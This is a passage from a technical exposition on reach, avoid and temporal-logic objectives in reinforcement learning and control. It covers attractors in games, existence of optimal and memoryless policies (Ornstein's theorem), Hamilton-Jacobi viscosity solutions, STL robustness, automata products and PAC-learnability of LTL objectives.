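An earlier section mentioned the attractor, the set of states from which the agent can force a win. We build it in layers:

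- A_0 is the target.
- A_(k+1) contains A_k and every state with an action a for which f(s,a,d) is in A_k for every reply d.

The layers stop growing after at most as many rounds as there are states, and the last one is the attractor. The rank of a state is the number of the first layer that contains it. Here is a small game:

| State | Options | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| gate | go to the target | 1 |
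| yard | one action; the opponent picks the target or the gate | 2 |
| road | shortcut: the opponent picks the target or the road; long way: go to the yard | 3 |
| trap | one action; the opponent picks the target or the trap | none |

The agent could reach the target in one step by taking the shortcut from the road, but the opponent can send it back every time. If the agent takes the long way, it reaches the target within three steps whatever the opponent does.

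For each state s of rank k + 1, let π(s) be an action that leads into A_k however the opponent replies. We prove by induction on k that an agent following π from a state of rank k reaches the target within k steps. For k = 0, the agent is already at the target. Now suppose the claim holds for all ranks up to k. From a state of rank k + 1, the agent moves to a state of rank at most k, and from there it needs at most k more steps, so it reaches the target within k + 1 steps.

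From a state outside the attractor, whatever the agent does, the opponent has a reply that keeps it outside, because otherwise the state would have been added in the next layer. An opponent who always picks such a reply keeps the agent from ever reaching the target. So from every state, either the agent can force a visit to the target or the opponent can prevent one, and neither needs memory.

The rank is the hitting time against the worst possible replies. If a fair coin replaced the opponent, an agent on the road could take the shortcut and reach the target with probability 1, in two steps on average, compared with 2.5 for the long way. Even the trap would be harmless, because the agent would get out eventually. An opponent can choose the bad outcome every time, but an endless run of bad outcomes has probability 0 under fair coin flips.

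Varonka and Watanabe's rule for exact values has the same form as the attractor. A state gets its exact value once some tight action leads only to states with exact values, so every random outcome of that action must meet the condition, as if an opponent could pick the outcome.

The order of moves matters too. Suppose the agent and the opponent each choose left or right, and the agent reaches the target if the choices match and otherwise stays where it is. An opponent who sees the agent's choice first can always avoid a match. If they choose at the same time, the agent can reach the target with probability 1 by flipping a coin at every step.

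### The largest reward an agent can guarantee

The attractor also solves the game with graded rewards, where the agent wants to guarantee the largest possible maximum. As in the earlier backward search, we work down from the highest reward, but each round now builds the attractor of the set containing all settled states and the states with the next highest reward. The reward considered in the round when a state joins is the largest maximum the agent can guarantee from that state. The actions recorded as states join form one memoryless policy that achieves this guarantee from every state.

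As with reach-avoid values, the number of steps remaining can go up. A poor reply by the opponent may take the agent to a state where the guaranteed reward is higher but takes longer to reach. The agent still makes progress, because each step either raises the level or keeps it the same and lowers the rank.

When an opponent chooses the transitions, the agent doesn't need to know the running maximum, although it did when they were random. If it has already received M, its guaranteed final score is the smallest value of max{M, v(s′)} over the opponent's replies, where v(s′) is the largest reward it can guarantee from s′. This equals the larger of M and the smallest v(s′), because taking the maximum with M commutes with taking the minimum over replies, though not with averaging. In the earlier gamble, an opponent would always choose the 0, so the agent should take the 1.2 whether it starts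 in m or arrives from s.

For safety, the players exchange roles, and the opponent tries to force the agent into the hazard. The states outside the opponent's attractor are those where the agent can stay safe for ever. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* defines its largest safe set this way, as the states from which some policy avoids failure whatever the disturbance.

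Its equation, however, allows for chance as well as an opponent, and takes the smaller of the current safety margin and the average future value. As γ approaches 1, the paper treats the states where a policy's value is zero or positive as exactly those from which the policy keeps the agent safe. This can be wrong when transitions are random. Suppose the margin is 1 now and the agent moves next to one of two absorbing states, the first with margin 1 and probability 0.9, the second with margin −1 and probability 0.1. The average is 0.8, so the value is positive, yet one run in ten ends in failure. If an opponent chose the next state instead, the value would approach −1, and its sign would correctly show that failure is possible.

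## When does no optimal policy exist?

With infinitely many states, an agent may get as close as it likes to a score that it can never attain. Suppose there is a state n for every positive whole number n. In state n, the agent can stop, which takes it to an absorbing state with a reward of 1 − 1/n, or continue to state n + 1. The numbered states have a reward of 0. By stopping late enough, the agent can score more than 0.9, 0.99 or any other number below 1. It can't score 1, because every stopping reward is below 1 and an agent that never stops scores 0.

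There is no largest achievable score here, so v*(s) must now mean the supremum, the smallest number that no score from s exceeds. This supremum is 1 in every numbered state. A policy is ε-optimal from s if it scores at least v*(s) − ε. The memoryless policy "stop if n is at least 1/ε, otherwise continue" is ε-optimal from every state.

The greedy policy is the worst possible one. Continuing always leads to a state with v* = 1 and stopping always leads to a lower value, so this time there are no ties, and a greedy agent continues for ever and scores 0.

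The hitting-time proof fails before its induction starts. It requires, for each state s, a plan that reaches a reward of v*(s) in a finite number of steps, τ_s. The numbered states have v* = 1, but no state has a reward of 1, so they have no such plan and no finite hitting time. Step 1 of the induction still holds, since v* stays at 1 while the agent continues, but there is no finite number of remaining steps on which to do the induction.

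### Conditions that restore an optimal policy

In a deterministic world, as an earlier section explained, an optimal policy exists if the reward takes finitely many values. It follows that ε-optimal policies exist for any bounded reward. If we round every reward down to a multiple of ε, the rounded rewards take finitely many values, so one memoryless policy is optimal for them from every state. Rounding lowers each reward by less than ε, so the same policy is ε-optimal for the original rewards.

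An optimal plan also exists if there is a deadline of N steps, the available actions form a compact set (such as all steering angles between two limits, inclusive), and f and r are continuous. The set of N-step plans is then compact too, and the score depends continuously on the plan, so some plan attains the largest score.

Without a deadline, compactness does not guarantee a largest reward. Suppose a point at position x, between 0 and 1, moves to x/2 at every step and earns a reward of 1 − x. The positions form a compact set and everything is continuous, but from any x above 0 the rewards rise towards 1 without reaching it. *Positive Dynamic Programming* (Peerzada, 2024) describes a 1969 theorem by Ashok Maitra, about sums of non-negative rewards, with a similar limit. Its conditions include compact actions and suitably continuous rewards and transitions, but it guarantees only an ε-optimal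 plan.

Discounting restores an optimal policy by changing the objective. In the stopping example, a discounted agent in state n gains by going one state further only if γ(1 − 1/(n+1)) exceeds 1 − 1/n, which means n² < 1/(1−γ). With γ = 0.9, the agent stops in state 4 and gets an undiscounted score of 0.75. With γ = 0.999, it stops in state 32 and gets about 0.969.

An optimal policy is easier to guarantee for avoidance, because it is enough for the agent to have finitely many actions, however many states there are. Some successor then always has an avoid value at least as high as the current state's, so the earlier lemma applies unchanged and every greedy policy is optimal.

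With random transitions, an optimal policy for the reach objective may not exist even when there are only two reward levels. Suppose stopping in state n leads to the goal with probability 1 − 1/n and otherwise to a dead end. The rewards are only 1 and 0, but the agent can again approach a success probability of 1 without attaining it. *How to Play in Infinite MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a ladder, where climbing higher before leaving improves the chance of success but the agent must eventually leave.

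### Gambling problems

Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage developed a general theory of such problems in their 1965 book *How to Gamble If You Must*. In each state, a gambler chooses from the available gambles, each of which is a probability distribution over the next state. As *Gambling Problems with a Limit Inferior Payoff* explains, the payoff is the limit superior of the utilities of the states, which is roughly the highest level to which they keep returning. If the utility is 1 in a set G and 0 elsewhere, the gambler receives 1 for visiting G infinitely often, whereas a max-over-time agent needs only one visit. We can turn the max-over-time objective into a limit superior payoff by adding the running maximum of the rewards to the state and using that maximum as the utility, because the running maximum never falls and its limit is therefore the largest reward.

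Finite problems have an optimal memoryless policy. An example of Donald Ornstein's shows that having finitely many states is not enough if the gambler has infinitely many gambles. Peerzada describes the example with payments, but it also works as an avoidance task. In state a, the agent chooses a whole number n. It enters the hazard with probability 1/n and otherwise goes to state b, which leads back to a. A memoryless policy takes the same risk on every visit, so it eventually enters the hazard with probability 1. An agent that remembers the number of visits can keep its total risk to at most ε, for any ε > 0, by accepting risks of at most ε/2, ε/4, ε/8 and so on.

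Hill (1979) proved that every gambling problem with finitely many states has ε-optimal policies that depend only on the current state and the time, and others that depend only on the current state and the number of visits to it.

### Ornstein's theorem

For reaching a goal, memoryless policies do much better. Let p*(s) again be the supremum of the probability of reaching the goal from state s. Suppose there are countably many states, meaning they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Ornstein (1969) proved in *On the existence of stationary optimal strategies* that for every ε > 0, a single memoryless policy reaches the goal with probability at least (1−ε)p*(s) from every state s. Ornstein also proved that if an optimal policy exists, then a memoryless optimal policy exists too. *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games* (2024) restates this second result.

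As in the hitting-time proof, the difficulty is that good policies for different starting states may choose different actions in the same state. Kiefer and colleagues present Ornstein's solution in a slightly weaker form, with an absolute error of ε instead of a relative one. They number the states x_1, x_2, … and fix actions in rounds, one for each state. Round i has an error allowance of ε_i = ε/2^(i+1).

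1. Choose a memoryless policy σ whose success probability from x_i is within ε_i² of the best that the earlier rounds still allow. To find one, take any policy that is close enough to the best. Nearly all its successes happen within some number of steps N. If each state has finitely many successors, the agent can visit only finitely many states in that time, and the theorem for finite problems supplies σ. (A chain of two-way choices can replace a choice among infinitely many successors.)
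2. Let G be the set of states from which σ is within ε_i of the best. Fix the actions of σ in G and leave all other actions open.
3. An agent that follows σ from x_i leaves G with probability at most ε_i. Leaving means entering a state where σ loses more than ε_i, and the expected loss from x_i is at most ε_i². So x_i keeps nearly all of its value, whatever later rounds choose outside G.
4. No other state loses more than ε_i either, because the agent can act as before until it enters G and follow σ from then on.

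The losses from all the rounds add up to at most ε.

Ornstein extended the theorem to sums of non-negative rewards, as long as the supremum is finite in every state. In this extension, the error has to be a fraction of the supremum rather than a fixed amount, as a simplified version of an example by David Blackwell shows. At stage n, an agent can cash in for 2^n − 1 or toss a fair coin, losing everything on tails and moving to stage n + 1 on heads. Planning to cash in k stages later is worth 2^n − 2^(−k), so the supremum is 2^n. A memoryless policy that cashes in at some stage m receives 2^m − 1 there, one unit less than the supremum, and a policy that never cashes in receives 0. Therefore, no memoryless policy is within half a unit of the supremum from every state. However, a policy that cashes in from stage 10 onwards is worth more than 99.9% of the supremum from every stage.

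When the states form a continuum, there may be no single memoryless policy that is close to optimal from every state. Peerzada describes Ornstein's example, in which the agent can reach the goal from every state with probability arbitrarily close to 1, but every memoryless policy has a starting state from which it succeeds with probability below one half. The memoryless policies don't fail by looping, because no state apart from the absorbing ones can occur twice in a run.

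Weaker guarantees survive if we choose a probability distribution over starting states in advance:

- Frid (1970), in *On a problem of D. Blackwell from the theory of dynamic programming*, proved that for every λ < 1 some memoryless policy secures at least a fraction λ of the supremum, with probability 1 over the choice of starting state.
- Orkin (1974), in *On Stationary Policies*, proved that if an optimal policy exists, some memoryless policy is optimal with probability 1 over the starting state.
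- Dubins, Maitra and Sudderth, in *Invariant Gambling Problems and Markov Decision Processes*, generalised results of this kind to a class of gambling problems in which the gambler may stop at any time.

*An Example in which Stationary Strategies are not Adequate* (Dubins and Sudderth, 1975) gives a more extreme case. The gambler can reach the goal from every state with probability as close to 1 as desired, but from one state every memoryless policy reaches it with probability 0. The example must violate one of the assumptions of Frid's theorem, which would otherwise give a memoryless policy that nearly always succeeds from that state.

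The agent can need more memory when it faces an opponent, even with countably many states. *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* shows that one bit of memory is enough for an ε-optimal policy from every state if the opponent has finitely many replies at each step. With infinitely many replies, the paper gives a game that the agent can win with probability 1 from every state, but only with infinite memory. If the agent remembers only the step number and a finite amount of other information, the opponent can make the agent's chance of winning arbitrarily small.

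### Utilities of whole histories

Ornstein's theorem concerns sums of rewards, and gambling theory uses limits. *Decision Problems with Expected Utility Criteria, I* (Kreps, 1977) lets the agent maximise the expectation of any function of the whole sequence of states, with countably many states and finitely many actions. It generalises the Bellman equation and two standard tests of a policy to this setting. A policy is conserving if its actions never lower the best achievable expected utility, and unimprovable if changing a single action never raises its expected utility.

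In a deterministic world, the test for an optimal policy depends on whether the objective is reach or avoid. For the largest reward, an unimprovable policy is optimal, because its scores solve the reach equation and v* is the least solution. A conserving policy may not be optimal, since "always continue" is conserving in the stopping example. For the smallest reward, a conserving policy is optimal, but an unimprovable one may not be. For example, suppose a policy steps into a hazard from a safe state where it could stay. Waiting once and then following the policy only delays entering the hazard, so no single change improves the policy.

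In *Decision Problems with Expected Utility Criteria, II*, Kreps also required the agent's preferences to stay the same over time, and studied when memoryless policies are optimal. A related working paper, *Markov Decision Problems II*, uses a summary of past rewards. In well-behaved problems, some optimal policy depends only on the current state and this summary. For the expected largest reward, the summary can be the running maximum.

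### The Hamilton-Jacobi equation

In continuous time, the state x moves with velocity f(x,u), where u is the control the agent applies at that moment. For a run that is in state x at time t and ends at time T, the reach value v(x,t) is the supremum, over all ways of choosing u over time, of the largest reward between t and T.

Over a short time h, the reach equation from the discrete setting holds approximately:

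v(x,t) ≈ max{ r(x), max_u v(x + h f(x,u), t + h) }.

Where v is smooth, the later value is about v(x,t) + h(∂_t v + ∇v·f(x,u)). Here ∂_t v is the rate at which v changes as time passes with x fixed, and ∇v is its slope in space. We write H(x,∇v) = max_u ∇v·f(x,u) for the fastest rate at which the agent can raise v by moving. As h shrinks to zero, the approximation becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi equation

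max{ r − v, ∂_t v + H(x,∇v) } = 0, with v(x,T) = r(x).

Neither term is positive, and at least one is zero. If r = v, no later reward can exceed the current one. Otherwise the second term is zero, so the gain from moving in the best direction equals the loss from having less time.

Hirsch and colleagues list the corresponding equations for other tasks. The avoid value satisfies min{ q − v, ∂_t v + H } = 0, and the reach-avoid value satisfies min{ q − v, max{ r − v, ∂_t v + H } } = 0.

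### Solutions with kinks

A value function v often has kinks, where ∇v doesn't exist. Suppose a point on a line can move in either direction at speeds up to 1, and its reward is x². With θ = T − t seconds left, the best policy is to move away from 0 at full speed, so v = (|x| + θ)². At x = 0 both directions are equally good, and the graph of v has a corner.

A function can satisfy the equation wherever it is smooth and still not be the true value function. Suppose the reward is 0 everywhere, so the true value is 0. The tent-shaped function w = max{0, θ − |x|} is also 0 at the deadline. Wherever w is smooth, it satisfies the equation, since ∂_t w = −1 and H = 1 inside the tent and both are 0 outside it. But w is positive at some states, even though no positive reward is reachable from them.

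Viscosity solutions exclude it with a test that uses smooth functions φ in place of v where v has a kink. A continuous function v is a viscosity solution of the reach equation if it has the right values at the deadline and meets two conditions:

- Wherever some smooth φ touches v from above, max{ r − v, ∂_t φ + H(x,∇φ) } ≥ 0.
- Wherever some smooth φ touches v from below, the same expression is ≤ 0.

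At the top of the tent, φ = θ touches w from above. It has ∂_t φ = −1 and zero spatial slope, so the expression equals max{−θ, −1}, which is negative, and w fails the test. The true value (|x| + θ)² passes the test at its corner because no smooth function can touch it from above there, and any smooth function φ that touches it from below makes the expression nonpositive, since ∂_t φ = −2θ and the spatial slope is at most 2θ in absolute value.

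Under mild continuity assumptions, Hirsch and colleagues prove that the value function is the only viscosity solution. Their theorem covers all the tasks they consider, including those with a disturbance, but only when the task has a final time.

### A value without an optimal control

A unique value function doesn't guarantee an optimal control, even with a deadline and a compact set of controls. Suppose a vehicle has position x and must always move left or right at speed 1, so its control u is −1 or 1. A second quantity y grows at rate 1 − |x|. Both x and y start at 0, the run lasts one second and the reward is y. To score 1, the vehicle would have to stay at x = 0, but it can't stand still. If it repeatedly moves out to distance h and back, its average distance from 0 is h/2 and it scores 1 − h/2. This score approaches 1 as h shrinks, so the value is 1, but no control attains it.

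The zigzags approach a trajectory that stays at x = 0, which the vehicle cannot follow. Hirsch and colleagues therefore use the compactness of the closure of the set of trajectories, which includes such limits, to prove that the value function is continuous. If the control u = 0 were allowed, the vehicle could follow the limit trajectory and the agent would have an optimal control. More generally, when there is no disturbance, an optimal control exists under their assumptions if the velocities available in each state form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two available velocities is also available.

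### A disturbance that cannot see the future

When an opponent chooses a disturbance d, such as wind, the velocity becomes f(x,u,d,t). The opponent's strategy δ maps the agent's control signal to a disturbance signal. It must be non-anticipative, meaning that if two control signals agree up to time t, so do the resulting disturbances. The disturbance can therefore react to the present control but not to future ones. The value is the infimum (greatest lower bound) over δ of the supremum over control signals, and the Hamiltonian becomes H = max_u min_d ∇v·f(x,u,d,t).

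In this setting, Hirsch and colleagues define the generalised reach-avoid task. The agent must stay within a constraint set until it reaches a target by time T, or stay within the constraint set until T and be in a terminal set at that moment. If ℓ is a function that is positive in the terminal set, the score is the larger of

- the reach-avoid score up to time T, and
- min{ ℓ(x(T)), smallest q between t and T }.

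For example, a drone might have to stay within 9 metres of an antenna for the whole of a 10-second gust, or until it reaches a landing pad.

The five standard tasks are special cases. Setting r = −∞ removes the target and q = +∞ removes the constraint:

| Task | r | q | ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be in the terminal set at T | −∞ | +∞ | free |
| Reach | free | +∞ | at most r at T |
| Avoid | −∞ | free | at least q at T |
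| Avoid, and be in the terminal set at T | −∞ | free | free |
| Reach-avoid | free | free | at most r at T |

The general task has the same differential equation as reach-avoid but a different final condition, v(x,T) = min{ q, max{ r, ℓ } }. Conversely, every sufficiently regular viscosity solution of that equation is the value of some generalised reach-avoid task.

The terminal function also lets an engineer solve a problem in stages. Hirsch and colleagues plan a ten-hour treatment with two drugs, in which two-hour infusions alternate with two-hour breaks. The patient has to reach a therapeutic threshold before toxicity gets too high. Hirsch and colleagues solve the last stage first, then use the values at its start as the terminal function ℓ for the stage before it, so the sudden changes at the breaks cause no difficulty.

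### What the sign guarantees

If the value is positive, for every disturbance strategy there is a control signal with which the agent succeeds. The signal may depend on the strategy, so there may be no single signal that works against every strategy. If the value is negative, the disturbance has a single strategy that makes every control signal fail.

A value of 0 does not determine whether the agent succeeds. If nothing moves and the score is always 0, the agent fails, because success requires a positive score. But suppose the disturbance drives the zigzagging vehicle, and the agent's score is 1 − y at the end of the second. The disturbance can bring this score arbitrarily close to 0 but never to 0, so the value is 0 even though the agent always succeeds.

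If there is no disturbance and there is a final time, a value of 0 means failure, because no control has a positive score. With unlimited time, a value of 0 is again ambiguous for avoidance. For example, if q is the distance to the hazard and the agent halves that distance every second, it never enters the hazard, but its avoid score is 0.

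## How do temporal-logic specifications become maxima and minima over time?

Reach, avoid and reach-avoid each cover one kind of task. An engineer may want to give a longer instruction, such as "visit both labs, never enter the stairwell, and keep going back to the charger". The engineer can write such instructions in temporal logic, which combines simple conditions using "and", "or", "not" and a few operators that refer to time.

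### Eventually, always and until

Each condition gets a function that is positive where the condition holds. Let r be the function for condition A and q the function for condition B.

| Formula | Example | Score of a trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| eventually A | at some point the robot is at its charger | max over t of r(s_t) |
| always B | the robot is never in the stairwell | min over t of q(s_t) |
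| B until A | the drone stays above 2 metres until it is on the landing pad | max over t of min{ r(s_t), min over κ < t of q(s_κ) } |

"Eventually" and "always" give the reach and avoid objectives. "Until" gives the version of the reach-avoid objective used by So and colleagues, which excludes q at the moment of arrival. This matters for the drone, which breaks the 2-metre condition on arrival because its height on the pad is 0. It can satisfy "until", but its score could never be positive if q were included at that moment.

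*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) defines "eventually" and "always" using "until". "Eventually A" means "true until A", and "always B" means "not eventually not B". The scores follow the same pattern, because the smallest value of q over time equals minus the largest value of −q.

### Robustness

We can score any formula by working from the inside out. The robustness of a formula φ at time t, written rob(φ, t), follows these rules:

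- For a basic condition with function g, it is g(s_t).
- For "not φ", it is −rob(φ, t).
- For "φ and ψ", it is the smaller of the two robustness values, and for "φ or ψ" the larger.
- For "next φ", it is rob(φ, t+1).
- For "eventually φ", it is the largest rob(φ, t′) over all t′ ≥ t, and for "always φ" the smallest.
- For "φ until ψ", it is the largest value, over t′ ≥ t, of the smaller of rob(ψ, t′) and the smallest rob(φ, κ) for t ≤ κ < t′.

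The robustness of the whole trajectory is the value at time 0.

Take a boat with the instruction "eventually reach the dock and always keep 1 metre clear of obstacles". The boat counts as docked within half a metre of the dock, so r is 0.5 minus its distance to the dock. Its clearance is its distance to the nearest obstacle, and q is the clearance minus 1. Suppose the boat stays put after time 4:

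| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to dock (m) | 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Clearance (m) | 3 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 2 | 2 |
| r | −3.5 | −2.5 | −1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| q | 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |

"Eventually reach the dock" has robustness 0.3, the largest value of r over time. "Always keep 1 metre clear" has robustness 0.4, the smallest value of q over time. Joining them with "and" gives a formula whose robustness is the smaller of the two, 0.3. This is positive, so the boat has carried out the instruction.

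The number also gives a margin of error. Maxima and minima never change by more than the numbers they are taken over, so if every measured distance were wrong by less than 0.3 metres, the boat would still have succeeded. If its clearance at time 4 had been 0.7 metres instead, the robustness would have been −0.3. The reach-avoid score would have stayed at 0.3, because the boat had already docked at time 3. The formula is the reach-always-avoid task. (The best achievable robustness is not simply the smaller of the best reach value and the best avoid value, as the next section explains.)

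Hirsch and colleagues note that the sign of robustness shows whether a trajectory satisfies any given temporal-logic formula. The size needs more careful interpretation. If one condition is in metres and another in metres per second, "and" compares unlike quantities, so changing the units can change which trajectory scores higher.

### True or false, or by how much

Linear temporal logic (LTL) uses conditions that are true or false at each step, such as "docked" or "not docked". If we give each condition the value 1 when true and −1 when false, the robustness of an LTL formula is also 1 or −1, so it indicates only whether the trajectory satisfies the formula.

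Signal temporal logic (STL) uses inequalities between real-valued signals, such as "clearance is above 1 metre", so its formulas have a margin that measures how far they are satisfied or violated. It also puts time bounds on the operators, so "eventually within 2 steps" takes the maximum over times 0, 1 and 2 only. For the boat, "reach the dock within 2 steps" has robustness −1, since the boat is 1 metre short of docking at time 2. In continuous time, the terminal function from the previous section handles some formulas with deadlines.

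A learning algorithm can use robustness as its reward. Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour (2025) do this in *HYPRL* for instructions that relate several agents to each other. In their main example, a firefighter and a medic must stay close together, and the medic may enter a burning square only after the firefighter has put out the fire there. They argue that with hand-picked rewards, such as +50 for a fire put out and −100 for losing contact, the medic would pace back and forth instead of going directly to a victim. They replace these rewards with the robustness of a formula about both agents' paths. Because a learner sees only finite runs, they use a version of the logic in which "always" means "until the run ends".

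They write that maximising the expected reward therefore raises the probability of satisfying the formula. This need not be true when transitions are random. Suppose one policy always has robustness 0.1, while another has robustness 5 or −0.1 with equal probability. The second has the higher average, 2.45, but satisfies the formula only half the time.

### Turning a formula into an automaton

The other main approach uses the probability of satisfying the formula and ignores the margin. It translates the formula into an automaton, a machine that switches between finitely many modes according to what happens in the environment. The mode records how much of the task the agent has done.

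Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, use the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. From the road, the car can stay on the road or drive to the station, and from the station it returns to the road. No memoryless policy works. A car that always stays on the road never gets petrol, and one that always drives to the station visits it repeatedly. Choosing at random doesn't help, because a car with any fixed chance of driving to the station will visit it infinitely often.

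The automaton has three modes, "never", "once" and "more than once", which count the visits. The car succeeds if the automaton enters "once" and stays there for ever. We now treat each pair of a location and a mode as a state:

| Combined state | Action | Next combined state |
|---|---|---|
| road, never | drive to the station | station, once |
| station, once | drive back | road, once |
| road, once | stay | road, once |

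This policy is memoryless on the combined states, so the car needs to remember only the mode. Perez and colleagues point out that nobody has to build the combined system in advance. A learner can update the environment and the automaton separately at each step and combine the results.

The task is now a reachability problem. In the example, the car has to reach "road, once", where it can succeed by staying. In general, the target is every combined state from which the agent can satisfy the formula with probability 1. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard two-step solution. We first find these states, which depend only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. We then maximise the probability of reaching them. An earlier section showed that one memoryless policy maximises this probability from every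 state.

Automata can be large. If a robot has to visit ten rooms in any order, the automaton needs a mode for each possible set of visited rooms, or 2^10 = 1,024 modes. On a floor plan with 400 squares, this gives more than 400,000 combined states.

Sharpless and colleagues avoid the automaton for tasks with two objectives. They add the best reward and the worst penalty so far to the state, then derive Bellman equations specific to these tasks. Their method keeps the margin, which the automaton discards, but the automaton works for every LTL formula.

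### Reaching a target again and again

A single maximum over time can't express "visit the charger infinitely often", because an agent that visits once gets the same largest reward as one that keeps returning.

In temporal logic, this instruction is "always eventually at the charger", meaning that at every moment there is still a visit to come. The rules for robustness give

min over t of ( max over t′ ≥ t of r(s_t′) ).

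The inner maximum is the largest reward from time t onwards. It never increases as t grows, and it converges to the limit superior of the rewards, which is the payoff in the gambling theory of the previous section. "Eventually always" reverses the order of the maximum and the minimum, which gives the limit inferior. The rewards eventually stay above any level lower than this limit.

Suppose a robot starts in a hall with a reward of 0 and can go to either of two chargers. One has a reward of 5 but is at the bottom of a chute, and from there the robot can only fall into a pit with a reward of 0, where it stays. The other has a reward of 3 and leads back to the hall. Going down the chute gives a maximum of 5 and a limit superior of 0, while going back and forth between the hall and the other charger gives 3 for both. Remembering the running maximum doesn't help maximise the limit superior, because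 past rewards don't affect it.

The hitting-time construction needs one change for "infinitely often". With the ordinary maximum, the policy may take any action once it has received the best reward, but here it must take one that lets the agent return to a target state. In a finite deterministic world, we can remove every target state from which the agent can't reach a target state again in one or more steps. Some of the remaining states may have relied on the ones we removed, so we repeat this until nothing changes. A policy that always takes a shortest route to the next remaining target state, even when it is already at one, visits these states infinitely often. This policy is memoryless, and the induction on hitting time shows that each return takes finitely many steps.

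Automata for LTL use the same idea. Under the Büchi condition, a run succeeds if it visits accepting modes infinitely often. Le and colleagues use the Rabin condition, which can also require the run to visit other modes only finitely often.

### Which formulas can an agent learn from finitely many samples?

If the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, it must estimate them from experience. The usual standard for learning algorithms is probably approximately correct (PAC). The user chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ, and the algorithm must return a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples may depend on ε, δ and the number of states and actions, but not on the unknown probabilities. PAC algorithms exist for discounted sums of rewards.

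In 2021, Yang, Littman and Carbin proved that such an algorithm exists for an LTL formula only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the formula is true. "Reach the dock within ten steps" meets this condition, but "eventually reach the dock", "always keep clear" and most instructions with "until" do not.

A room with two levers shows why. Each pull has a tiny probability p of having an effect. When it does, one lever sends the agent to the goal and the other drops it into a pit, but the agent doesn't know which is which. An agent that always pulled the right lever would reach the goal with probability 1. If the algorithm has a million samples and p is one in a hundred million, then with probability 99% nothing happens in any of the samples, and the algorithm has learned nothing about which lever is which. For any policy it then returns, the probabilities of success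 under the two possible arrangements add up to at most 1, so the policy can't be close to optimal under both. Taking more samples doesn't solve the problem, because for any number of samples, p can be so small that probably nothing happens in any of them.

The problem is hard because nobody has a bound on the hitting time. The best policy needs 1/p pulls on average, here a hundred million, and nobody could infer this from the number of states and actions. If the designer knew that the best policy nearly always arrives within H steps, they could replace "eventually" with "within H steps", which the agent can learn. In a deterministic world, the number of states gives such a bound.

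Safety has the same problem. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) gives an example, which Perez and colleagues retell, where the agent must stay in one state for ever. One of its two actions always keeps it there, and the other leads out with probability p. The actions look identical until the agent has seen that transition, although choosing the second repeatedly is certain to fail in the end.

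### What discounting gains and loses

Discounting makes the lever problem easy because it reduces the value of reaching the goal to almost nothing. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 on arrival, even the best policy scores about one millionth, so every policy is nearly optimal.

*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) generalises this idea to uniformly continuous objectives and proves that a PAC algorithm exists for each of them. An objective is uniformly continuous if, for every ε > 0, there is some H such that any two runs that agree for the first H steps have scores within ε of each other. "Eventually" isn't uniformly continuous, since two runs can agree for any finite number of steps even if only one of them ever reaches the goal.

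The discounted maximum of Gottipati and colleagues, the largest γ^t r_t, does meet the condition if rewards are bounded. With rewards between 0 and 1, two runs that agree for H steps differ by at most γ^H, so looking 459 steps ahead is enough at γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01. Yang and colleagues apply their theorem to a discounted form of temporal logic and to reward machines, automata that reward the agent according to its history.

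These discounted objectives can have different optimal policies from the original formula. Suppose one route reaches the goal in one step with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails, while a second always reaches it in 12 steps. At γ = 0.99, the first scores 0.891 and the second about 0.886, so the agent takes the less reliable route. With a higher γ, the same problem occurs for longer routes. Alur and colleagues proved that no method of assigning discounted rewards can always avoid this problem if the designer must choose the rewards without knowing the transition probabilities.

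Discounted rewards can still work under extra assumptions. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) rewards the agent whenever the automaton enters an accepting mode. It proves that, under an assumption common in this literature, a policy that maximises the discounted reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. Chang and Bansal object that an earlier group of such methods is correct only when a parameter passes a threshold that depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

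### Average rewards

The long-run average reward has no discount factor to set, but it is unaffected by anything that happens only finitely often. Le and colleagues point out that if rewards depend only on the current move, a car that visits the station once and then stays on the road has the same average reward as one that never visits. No such reward can express "exactly once", even if the designer knows all the probabilities.

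A reward machine solves this by giving a reward of 1 for each step in the mode "once" and 0 otherwise. For other formulas, an agent rewarded just for being in a region where it could succeed might circle in a part of the region that contains no accepting mode. The general construction therefore gives the full average reward only to an agent that settles into one of a chosen set of loops, all of which satisfy the formula. Le and colleagues prove that maximising the average reward then maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. They also give an algorithm that solves a series of discounted problems with γ approaching 1 and finds an optimal policy in the limit. This settled a question Alur and colleagues had left open: whether any algorithm could learn LTL objectives in the limit without extra information about the environment.

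Kazemi, Perez and colleagues want an agent to learn during a single unbroken run, without being reset to a starting state (*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, 2025). They assume that the agent can get from any state of the environment to any other, or a slightly weaker condition. Adding an automaton can destroy this property. For example, once the car's automaton is in "more than once", it can never return to an earlier state. They construct reward machines that preserve the property, and in their experiments the agent reliably found optimal policies where earlier methods failed.

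Their method applies only to absolute liveness formulas, which a bad start can't spoil. "Charge infinitely often" is such a formula, but "never collide" is not. The closest alternative is "eventually, never collide again", which a robot can satisfy after any finite number of collisions. This may be acceptable in a simulator, but not for a robot that must avoid even one collision.

### Guarantees from extra knowledge, or in the limit

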